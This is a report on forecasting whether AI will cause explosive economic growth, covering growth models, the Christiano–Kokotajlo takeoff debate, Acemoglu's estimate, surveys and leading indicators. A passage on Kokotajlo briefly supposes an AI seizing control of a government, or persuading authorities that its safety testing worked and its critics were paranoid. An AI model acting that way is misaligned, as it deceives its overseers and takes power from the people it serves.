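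Other economists focus on automating research rather than factories and offices. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research fields that improve one another's tools, in an economy that spends part of its rising output on more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When they fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors in a simple simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

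Growth can start slowly even if an explosion is only six years away. If growth followed the simple path described earlier, from 2% to an explosion after exactly six years, it would be about 2.4% after one year, 4% after three and 12% after five. The simulation is more complicated, and its growth may rise sooner. In both cases, the six years begin when AI takes over all software research. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but people still do part of the research, so weak productivity figures up to 2026 are hardly evidence against this theory.

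An explosion in AI research could also happen without any change in national output. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. He applies the bottleneck formula to research, so the tasks AI can't do limit total research output however much other work it does. For progress to keep accelerating, AI must become able to do more kinds of research task. It must also do each task with less computing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

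Tadepalli compares two kinds of progress, in the range of tasks and in efficiency, with the research effort each takes. A return above 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research produces more than enough progress to sustain the next. His central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1, which happens in 49% of his simulations. The return for efficiency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. If it is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually speeds up progress by only about 5%, so explosive growth would take a long time to arrive.

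| Model and settings | Early growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, standard | 23% in 2027 | Over 30% once AI can do 50% to 70% of tasks |
| GATE, with all three brakes | 12% once AI can do 40% of tasks | Explosive near full automation |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 2.0% in 2020 | 2.5% in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry's pace | 4.2% in 2020 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
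| Davidson and colleagues, software research automated | Not given | Infinite output within six years |

A forecaster can't combine the explosive growth of one case with the slow start of another. Data showing ordinary growth count strongly against the standard version of GATE and against the computer-industry case with its 2020 start. They fit Jones and Tonetti's historical case very well, but growth in that case is still 2.5% in 2075, so it can't support a forecast of 30% growth by 2040.

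### Christiano and Kokotajlo on whether output moves first

All these models forecast growth itself. People who worry about the dangers of AI also ask whether growth would give any warning before AI became powerful enough to decide the world's future. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that it would. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes him as saying that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first year in which it doubles. Similarly, it will double over eight years before it first doubles in two.

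Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be the fastest growth in history, since world output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. He allows for a much faster boom later, but expects a four-year doubling to come first. History mostly supports that order. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long, and the precedent it found was between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, a period for which any estimate of output is very rough.

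The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy. In that case, output would jump only when AI was about to become transformative.

One reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* tests this with a simple model in which total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. The next table works backwards from that year, holding human output constant.

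| Years before the one-year doubling | AI output at the start of the year, compared with human output | Growth caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 7% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Over the four years before the one-year doubling, AI alone almost doubles total output, and any growth in human output takes it past double, so Christiano's order just holds. It fails if AI output grows much faster. If AI output rose tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output, and AI would have added less than 13% to total output over the previous four years.

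If Christiano's order and the tripling model are both right, output will not double in a single year before about 2030, because growth in 2026 fits the fifth year before a one-year doubling, or just barely the fourth, but not the third. The same data are much weaker evidence about whether output will double in a single year in 2040. They also can't refute Christiano's prediction itself, since only a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it could do that.

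Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, thinks such conclusions give false comfort. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might require different AI abilities and follow after different delays. He sees no reason to assume that growth would come first.

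Speeding up the whole economy means replacing workers in many jobs, which requires AI that is cheaper than people, along with new factories and robots. But taking control of a government might require only one very clever system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI with harmful aims might not even need that much power, and might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety testing had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Governments could also keep their best AI secret in a new cold war, so that nobody used it to make ordinary goods.

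European conquest is Kokotajlo's main precedent. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, yet world output was still on roughly its old trend and did not accelerate much until about 1850. Anyone relying on economic growth to detect Europe's advantage would have noticed it far too late. Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is imperfect and that the point of no return might instead come years after growth accelerates. There was also other evidence of the conquest at the time, since the people it affected saw ships and soldiers.

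Jones supports part of this argument from a very different starting point. In the paper behind his talk, he argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, his name for bottleneck tasks, but that breaking one link can do great harm. A criminal with an AI that is superhuman at software could attack the financial system long before the same AI had much effect on productivity.

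A year of ordinary output growth should therefore change the forecasts of Christiano's and Kokotajlo's followers by very different amounts. Suppose a follower of each gave a 30% chance to decisive AI by the end of 2029. Christiano's follower expects output to double in a year at about that time, with growth building up as in the table, so that growth in 2026 should have been at least seven percentage points above normal. If decisive AI was coming by the end of 2029, this person thinks 2026 had only a 5% chance of being an ordinary year. Kokotajlo's follower thinks growth may not rise until after decisive AI arrives, and puts that chance at 90%. Both think an ordinary year was 95% likely if decisive AI was not coming so soon. After seeing an ordinary year, Christiano's follower should lower the 30% forecast to 2%, and Kokotajlo's follower should lower it only to 29%.

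Weak productivity data still slightly lower the second person's forecast. They favour Kokotajlo's order of events over Christiano's only for someone who already has other strong evidence that decisive AI is close.

Forecasters also can't use Kokotajlo's argument to defend a growth forecast. In one of his scenarios, world growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, because robots and other inventions take years to deploy while AI research advances quickly. Growth could then look ordinary right up to the jump, but a forecaster would still have to say when the jump was due. If an AI gained decisive power in 2028 and growth took off in 2033, a forecast of 30% growth by 2030 would have been wrong even though Kokotajlo was right about the danger.

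## Forecasting from present effects and forecasting from trends

The growth models require an assumption about how much work AI will be able to do, and by when. A present-effects forecast starts from the gains AI produces today and holds AI's abilities roughly fixed. A trajectory forecast extends a trend, such as the growth of AI's abilities, and derives the economic effects from it. Present-effects forecasts usually predict small gains, while forecasts of explosive growth nearly always come from extending trends.

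Weak productivity data fit the low growth forecasts but give only limited support to the method behind them, because a forecaster who assumes that AI will stop improving could be right about 2026 and badly wrong about 2036.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's forecast relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by their average cost saving. Similarly, if flour makes up 10% of a bakery's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 2%.

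Cunningham lists the figures that Acemoglu put into the formula in 2024:

- AI could do, or help with, 20% of the tasks in the US economy.
- Using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those tasks, which is 4.6% of all tasks.
- It would cut the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27% on average. Labour makes up about 57% of the total cost, so the total cost falls by 15.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.71% over ten years. Acemoglu calls this an upper limit, because the 27% comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, where success depends on context, lowers the estimate to below 0.53%.

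A critic of this forecast can replace any input and see what happens.

| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.71% | 0.07 |
| AI can help with 50% of tasks | 1.8% | 0.18 |
| Profitable for 50% of those | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Labour cost falls by 50% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| All three at 50% | 7.1% | 0.7 |
| All three at 100% | 57% | 4.6 |

Progress in AI has made all three inputs look too low. The 20% came from an assessment of GPT-4, released in 2023, but models can now work for hours on their own. A year after Acemoglu, Arnon estimated that AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP. The 23% came from research on software that recognises images. Korinek and McKelvey found that the price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen by about 97% a year. AI should therefore now be profitable for more tasks. The 27% came from early experiments in which people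 worked with AI assistants. An AI that finishes the whole task could save more, unless someone has to spend a long time checking its work.

Nobody has measured all three again, so the 50% figures are only illustrations. Together they raise the forecast tenfold, to 0.7 points a year. A gain of that size would matter a great deal for public finances, but it is still less than half of what Goldman Sachs expects.

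The last row is the most useful for judging explosive growth. Even if AI did every task in the economy with no labour cost, the formula would give growth of only 4.6% a year for ten years. The formula is inaccurate for such large changes, but the exact arithmetic still gives only 8.8%. Growth of 30% requires something that the formula leaves out, such as AI workers producing more AI workers. Acemoglu's method would give a low number even if growth were about to explode, so the low number is little evidence against explosive growth.

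### Treating AI as a one-time shock

Acemoglu's calculation treats AI as a one-time shock. It takes the technology roughly as it stood in 2023 and spreads its effects over a decade, although developers release better models every few months. Firms in 2033 will be adopting the AI of 2032, and experiments from 2023 provide very little evidence about it.

This is a weakness, but correcting for it need not change the forecast much. Suppose a new shock as large as the one Acemoglu estimates arrives every two years and each takes ten years to absorb. Eventually five would be under way at once, adding about 0.35 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The effect would be much larger only if each shock were bigger than the last or AI sped up invention itself.

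Acemoglu largely leaves out AI's effect on invention. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this omission the biggest problem with his paper, and argues that even a mild change in how researchers work could double productivity growth. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Acemoglu deliberately stopped at ten years and doubted that anyone could forecast the effect on research further ahead. That limit is reasonable for a forecast that ends in 2034, but it means his figure shouldn't be used to argue about 2045.

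Several other low forecasts rely partly on Acemoglu's estimates. Cunningham's collection shows that a study of Europe for the International Monetary Fund reused his 23% and 27% figures, and that Arnon reused the 23%. If image recognition was a poor guide to what language models would make profitable, all three forecasts share the error. The European study also shortened the period to five years, on the grounds that the method could not capture AI's longer-term effects. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure.

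### From capability to output

A trajectory forecast of explosive growth makes four claims, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. AI's abilities keep improving at something like their recent pace.
2. Better abilities let AI do more work that people would pay for.
3. Firms adopt AI for a large share of that work.
4. Adoption raises total output enormously.

The evidence is strongest for the improvement in abilities. METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour. Extending that trend would have given a prediction of eight hours by December 2026. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the prediction was about right or slightly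 too low.

Scores on reasoning tests have risen even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment, and leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in November. According to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in another post that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

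The trend could still slow, because developers have relied on rapidly growing inputs to maintain it. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing used to train models doubles every six months, and notes that such growth becomes increasingly hard to sustain. If the largest cloud companies' investment kept growing as fast as analysts expected for 2026, it would reach $4.7 trillion in 2030, or about 15% of today's US output. More efficient methods could make up for slower spending, but we can't assume that spending will keep growing this fast through the 2030s.

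The step from ability to useful work is less certain because real jobs are messier than tests. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* suggests that messiness may shorten the tasks AI can handle by a constant factor without slowing the rate of improvement. If AI could handle tasks only a fifth as long in real work as in tests, and that length doubled every seven months, it would reach the current test level in about 16 months.

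Reliability may be a bigger problem. Suppose an AI completes an eight-hour task half the time. If checking the result takes an hour, and a person redoes every failure, the average task takes five hours of human time, a saving of three. If checking takes four hours, the AI saves no time. A model can therefore improve a lot on a test before it becomes worth using for a particular job, and that change can be sudden.

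Adoption is slower still. The Forecasting Research Institute cites an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of US working hours in 2024. Economists in its survey expected that share to reach 10% by 2030, and only 24% even if AI progress is rapid. These figures count hours of work that AI assists, which is much less than replacing those hours.

The last claim, that output will rise enormously, has the weakest evidence. Researchers have measured gains in particular jobs, but economists cannot yet firmly attribute a large rise in any country's output to AI use, and bottleneck tasks could limit the total gain. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped over eight months, in a year when US productivity grew at its ordinary post-war rate. This shows that a spectacular test result is a very poor guide to output in the same year, though eight months is too short to show that test scores and productivity are unrelated.

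### How uncertainty multiplies along the chain

Suppose someone is fairly optimistic about each claim and wants to estimate the probability that AI will bring explosive growth by 2045. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Claim | Probability, if the earlier claims hold | Probability that all claims so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities keep improving | 80% | 80% |
| They become useful work | 70% | 56% |
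| Firms adopt it widely | 60% | 34% |
| Output rises explosively | 50% | 17% |

This forecaster gives each claim at least a 50% chance, yet should give explosive growth only a 17% chance. The forecast is also sensitive to small changes in these probabilities. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 30%, and lowering each by ten gives 8%.

Favorable evidence about one claim has a limited effect on the final probability. If the forecaster became certain that abilities would keep improving, the final probability would rise only from 17% to 21%. If the forecaster instead became certain of the last claim, it would double to 34%.

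Each probability in this calculation has to assume that the earlier claims are true. Firms have a much stronger reason to adopt AI if it can already do most useful work reliably, so judging adoption by the AI of 2026 gives too low a probability. A sceptic could also make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into 20 steps and giving each a 90% chance, which comes to 12%. And a claim can partly fail. If firms adopted AI half as widely as expected, growth might still be far above normal, or the explosion might arrive ten years late.

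### When a trend is worth extending

Extending a trend is reasonable when the trend has a long record, a known cause and no limit close by, and when someone has measured how wrong similar past forecasts were, though few trends do well on all four criteria.

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured past errors for technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They collected cost records for 66 technologies, made forecasts from earlier dates using only the data from before those dates, and compared them with what happened. They treat the logarithm of cost as falling at a steady average rate with random surprises each year. In the simplest version of their model, a forecaster who has *m* years of data and looks *t* years ahead should expect a typical error of

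*K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

where *K* is the size of a typical yearly surprise. The *t* inside the root comes from future surprises piling up. The *t*²/*m* comes from having misjudged the trend, an error that grows every year the forecaster relies on it.

| Years of data | Typical error 5 years ahead | Typical error 15 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.9 *K* | 6.9 *K* |
| 30 | 2.4 *K* | 4.7 *K* |
| 80 | 2.3 *K* | 4.2 *K* |

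METR's record of task lengths covers about seven years. A record that short is nearly as good as a long one for forecasting five years ahead, but much worse for forecasting 15 years ahead. The formula also assumes that the trend does not change. Technologies that fail early rarely leave decades of cost data, so the errors for a new technology are probably larger.

Knowing the cause of a trend helps a forecaster judge how long it can last. Fisher and Severini cite a finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Research effort must then double every 13 years to keep progress steady, so anyone who extends a technology trend is also forecasting that people will keep paying for the growing research effort.

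People have misjudged limits in both directions. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams saw that coal extraction kept doubling and took this as a general law of progress. Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks that most growth eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, fitted such a curve to internet use and got a ceiling of about 72%. Use in the United States has since passed 90%, though Modis did say that his forecast was only rough. Forecasters need evidence about limits whether they predict that growth is about to level off or that it has no limit.

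Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes over AI's long-term effects are mostly about history and philosophy, because data can't settle which curve or period to use. They put a heavy burden of proof on people who say that AI will certainly transform society. That is fair to anyone who claims certainty, but some trajectory forecasts are easy to test. The prediction for 2026 based on METR's trend, for example, turned out well. Later events have also weakened some of the evidence in *Making AI Inevitable*. It cites Acemoglu's worry that an AI trained on human behaviour could not do better than people, which is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026.

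The best evidence on experts' long-range forecasts comes from world politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes, where specialists had no advantage in the short run.

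So expertise can improve forecasts made decades ahead, and a good short-range record is some reason to trust a long-range forecast on the same subject. People who forecast AI's abilities have begun to build such a record, but nobody has one for predicting when AI will accelerate an economy. Professional forecasters were late to notice the last two turns in US productivity. Tetlock and colleagues also chose things that change slowly, to give the experts a fair chance, and explosive growth would be much harder to forecast.

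Sceptics also extend a trend. They expect growth of about 2% a year because the United States has grown at roughly that rate for generations, a far longer record than METR's. But throughout that period machines needed people to work with them. If AI removed that requirement, the long record would be a poor guide, as data on horses would have been for transport after the car. The 2% trend is the safer basis for a 2027 forecast, since firms can't replace most of their workers in a year. For 2045, the choice between the two trends depends on whether AI can take over nearly all work, which can't be determined from either record.

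### What forecasters expect from very capable AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey separates these questions better than any other. Its researchers recruited 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked in the industry and half in policy. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions.

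They forecast US growth as they actually expected it to turn out, and then under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
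- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can assist in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. In the rapid scenario, respondents therefore had to assume that AI's abilities had improved and that it could turn those abilities into useful work. They still had to judge adoption and its effect on output.

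On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The next table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth.

| Group | Expected, 2025–2029 | Expected, 2045–2049 | Rapid AI, 2025–2029 | Rapid AI, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
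| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

All four groups expect growth of about 2.5% a year for the rest of this decade, above the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts. Even if machines outperform people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year around 2050, slower than in the post-war boom. But economists are much less sure about growth in that scenario. They typically give a 10% chance that it will be below 1% and a 10% chance that it will be above 7%.

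These numbers need some caution because only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey. The researchers corrected for economists' experience and location, but people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts may differ in other ways. The survey screen also displayed past growth rates prominently, which the researchers think may have pulled forecasts towards those rates. The survey closed in February 2026, before the year's largest jumps in AI capability, so economists might now give rapid progress more than a 14% chance.

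That would barely change their growth forecast. Their medians imply growth of about 2.3% if AI progress is slow or moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would lift the average from about 2.5% to 2.8%. In February 2026 the institute questioned a separate panel, whose members thought rapid progress more likely than the main sample did but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

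### Disagreement about effects

Cunningham concluded from published forecasts that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by dividing the variance of economists' growth forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variance, growth in 2025–2029 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
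| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Nearly all the variance that comes from disagreement is about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI. The pattern is almost the same for growth around 2050.

The 0.3% probably understates disagreement about AI itself. For this calculation the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so when one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the difference counts as disagreement about effects. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent may have imagined AI that just passes the threshold while another imagined AI far beyond it. The researchers acknowledge this second problem but think it is small, because respondents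 described fairly similar kinds of AI in their written explanations.

Cunningham and the institute may both be right about the people they studied. An economist who expects 3.3% growth from very capable AI has little reason to change their growth forecast if it arrives sooner or later. For someone who expects 30%, going from a 14% chance of such AI to certainty would raise expected growth from about 6% to 30%. Disagreement about when AI will arrive therefore matters a lot among people who expect its effects to be huge, and Cunningham's collection includes some forecasts of that kind.

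Economists probably expect much smaller effects than AI researchers mainly because they see bottlenecks as a serious limit on growth, as Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. The survey only partly supports this. Robots in the rapid scenario can work in any home or factory, which removes many of the obvious bottlenecks, yet economists still expected ordinary-looking growth. In their written explanations, they also cited slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

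This is a problem for anyone who forecasts explosive growth mainly from capability trends. Another record score on a reasoning test supports the claim that AI's abilities will keep improving, which most of the surveyed economists already accept. Changing their growth forecasts would take evidence that firms can put capable AI to work quickly and that total output then rises. Productivity data bear directly on that question, but the 2026 figures can't settle it because AI as capable as the rapid scenario describes has not yet been used throughout the economy.

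### A budget forecast made ahead of the data

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, already includes some expected gains from AI in its forecasts. In January 2026, it listed the adoption of generative AI among the reasons for its forecast of 1.8% annual growth in 2027 and 2028 (CBO 2026). In February, it added a productivity adjustment for AI to its main projections for the first time, according to Luck's CSIS article.

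The adjustment is small. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* puts it at 0.1 percentage points for 2026 to 2036, and the reporters Lawder and Cowan give the same figure as a yearly rate. At that rate, output would be about 1% higher after ten years. The Trump administration, by comparison, expects total growth of 3.0% a year.

Luck describes the adjustment as a bet on the optimists' reading of the productivity data and warns that a mistake could add $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years. Little of that risk comes from the adjustment itself. CBO estimates that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes ten-year deficits by about $300 billion. The $2.2 trillion corresponds to a fall of about 0.7 points, which would happen if the faster productivity growth since 2022 turned out to be temporary.

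An addition of 0.1 points is also much closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to the optimists'. CBO made it before any national data showed a gain from AI, and national data are unlikely ever to confirm or refute such a small change. But CBO had to make some forecast about AI, because leaving out the adjustment would have meant forecasting that AI adds nothing.

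## Indicators that could move before output does

Growth can look ordinary until a few years before an explosion, so forecasters would like to find leading indicators, which are measures that should move before output and productivity do. A useful indicator moves early if explosive growth is coming and not otherwise, but people often check only the first condition.

The family with the insulated loft could check their roof for snow before the heating bill arrives. Snow lasts longer on a well-insulated house because less heat escapes through the roof to melt it. But in a hard frost, snow stays on every roof, so the family would learn nothing about their insulation from it.

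The next table takes a forecaster who gives explosive growth a 30% chance and watches three imaginary indicators.

| Chance of a rise if an explosion is coming | Chance of a rise if it is not | Forecast after a rise | Forecast after no rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| 30% | 3% | 81% | 24% |

An indicator with the chances in the top row will probably rise, as people who expect an explosion predict, but the forecaster should ignore the rise because everyone else should have predicted it too. An indicator with the chances in the bottom row probably won't rise whether or not an explosion is coming, so a year without a rise barely matters, but a rise would be strong evidence.

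### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for early signs of an economic singularity, a point after which computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. He dated it to when growth passes 20% a year. His tests are based on a growth model in which computers and software improve quickly and can easily replace other inputs. Businesses therefore use more and more of them, until the economy consists mostly of information technology producing more information technology. In one simulation, growth passes 20% when about 80% of all income goes to the owners of capital, and growth runs out of control after about 70 years.

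His six tests check whether the US economy has started moving toward explosive growth. They use only data from before ChatGPT's release.

| What Nordhaus looked for | What he found | Does Stanford's tracker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital that easily replaces labour | Unclear | No, too hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | No | Yes |
| A rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but about 100 years from the singularity | Yes |
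| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | No, it could move either way |
| A rising share of information technology in all capital | Yes, but over 100 years from the singularity | Yes |
| Large productivity gains missing from official statistics | No | Not yet, too hard to measure |

Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near, though he thought that the tests could give early warning of one. He showed that the economy was not close to a singularity in the 2010s, but his two estimates of 100 years or more do not establish that one was a century away. Nordhaus (2015), an earlier version of the paper, found that capital's share of US income had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and extended that trend in a straight line until the share reached 80%. This assumes that the rise will not accelerate, but acceleration is what the tests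 are supposed to detect.

### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Erik Brynjolfsson directs, now runs a monthly successor to these tests. It keeps three of them and adds other measures, for a total of 12 indicators. The lab left out the other three tests. According to its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), two are hard to measure regularly, although the lab hopes to add unrecorded productivity gains later.

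It dropped the ratio of capital to output because economists can't be sure which way explosive growth would move it, so neither a rise nor a fall would be evidence for such growth. Firms might pile up AI equipment before it produces much, which would raise the ratio. But an economy that ran on machines that earned back their price in six months would have capital worth only half a year's output, compared with about 2.5 years' worth in the United States today.

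The lab rates each indicator by comparing it with a simulated history in which nothing unusual happens:

1. It fits a straight-line trend, plus the usual swings around it, to data from about 1997 to 2019.
2. It simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019, with the trend held flat at its 2010 level.
3. It compares the indicator's average over the latest year with the simulated values.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) compares each indicator with simulations. An indicator above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of an AI-driven transformation, one above 95% counts as strong evidence, and one in the bottom 20% counts as evidence against. In June 2026, seven indicators were neutral, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Real interest rates moved from neutral to mild evidence in the 1 July update.

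| Rating in July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Ten-year real interest rate; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in TFP, in labour productivity and in energy use; capital's share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

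The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation, although half of the indicators point towards one. Simply counting them could make it seem that explosive growth had become much more likely.

The two strong ratings deserve the least weight because both indicators were rising long before modern AI. In Nordhaus's figures, software and research grew from 1.5% of private capital in 1960 to 3.5% in 1990 and 5.2% in 2012. The lab itself describes the latest data for both indicators as continuing a historical upward trend.

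A continuing trend earns a strong rating because the simulations hold the trend at its 2010 level after that year. Suppose a share has always risen by half a point a year and typically strays one point from its trend. By 2026 it will be eight points above its 2010 level, while only 5% of the simulations will be more than about 1.6 points above that level. The share gets the top rating even though its trend hasn't changed. If the lab had extended the old trend to 2026, the same share would have fallen in the middle of the simulations.

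The lab chose this method because it wanted a persistent trend to count as evidence. That is defensible if an explosion would come at the end of a long process of automation, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model. But capital's share could easily have kept rising without AI. If the chance of a continued rise was 95% with an explosion on the way and 80% without one, the rise should lift a 30% forecast of an explosion only to 34%.

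Four of the other ten indicators are rated mild. An indicator that has not changed still has a 20% chance of being rated mild or strong, so if none of the ten had changed, about two would still be expected to get one of those ratings by chance. If the indicators were independent, four or more would do so about 12% of the time. But they are not independent, because a boom in building data centres would raise spending on computing equipment, the stock of software and the demand for electricity together. Data centres also use electricity whether or not they are profitable.

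Several of the neutral ratings add little either. The lab says it prefers direct measures of economic impact to more speculative leading indicators, and three of the 12 are the growth of output, TFP and labour productivity. A forecaster who has already allowed for weak productivity growth should not lower the forecast again because the tracker rates that growth neutral.

The most useful indicators on the list are probably the two that trace spending through the supply chain. Suppose a buyer pays $100 for a circuit board. The manufacturer pays $30 in wages, keeps $40 for the owners of its buildings and machines, and spends $30 on parts. If half the price of the parts also goes to owners of capital, capital's share of the $100 is 55%. A share of 100% would mean machines made electronics with no paid human work at any stage, which is very close to the loop that Erdil and Besiroglu expect to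 cause explosive growth.

This share is less likely to rise if AI only helps people work a little faster, and it would have to rise a long way before machines could reproduce themselves. For electronics it is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. These figures are decent evidence that the loop has not started, but they don't help in judging whether it will start in 2035.

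### What interest rates reveal about expectations

Interest rates could move years before AI affects output, because they depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of explosive growth would raise interest rates sharply. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save and a good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, borrowers would have to offer much higher rates to find lenders. Expecting AI to kill everyone would have the same effect, because people would have little reason to save for the future.

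The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey formula:

real interest rate = impatience + curvature × growth of consumption

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year, even if they will be no richer by then. Curvature is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, someone whose spending doubles gets half as much benefit from the next dollar. The table assumes impatience of 1% a year.

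| Growth of consumption per year | Real rate, curvature 0.5 | Real rate, curvature 1 | Real rate, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3% |
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

Chow and colleagues use a curvature of 1 as their benchmark. Real rates of 2% are about what rich countries have today, while 31% would be unprecedented. They also find, using inflation-linked bonds and long-range forecasts from 89 countries, that higher expected growth has gone with higher real rates. But those data cover ordinary differences in growth, so applying the result to 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond the observed range.

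In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong.

A third possibility is that investors take an explosion seriously but think it less likely than not. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year for ten years and then, if an explosion comes, by 30% a year for the next 20. With impatience of 1% and a curvature of 1, the 30-year real rate depends on the probability of the explosion as follows.

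| Probability that investors give the explosion | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 21.1% |

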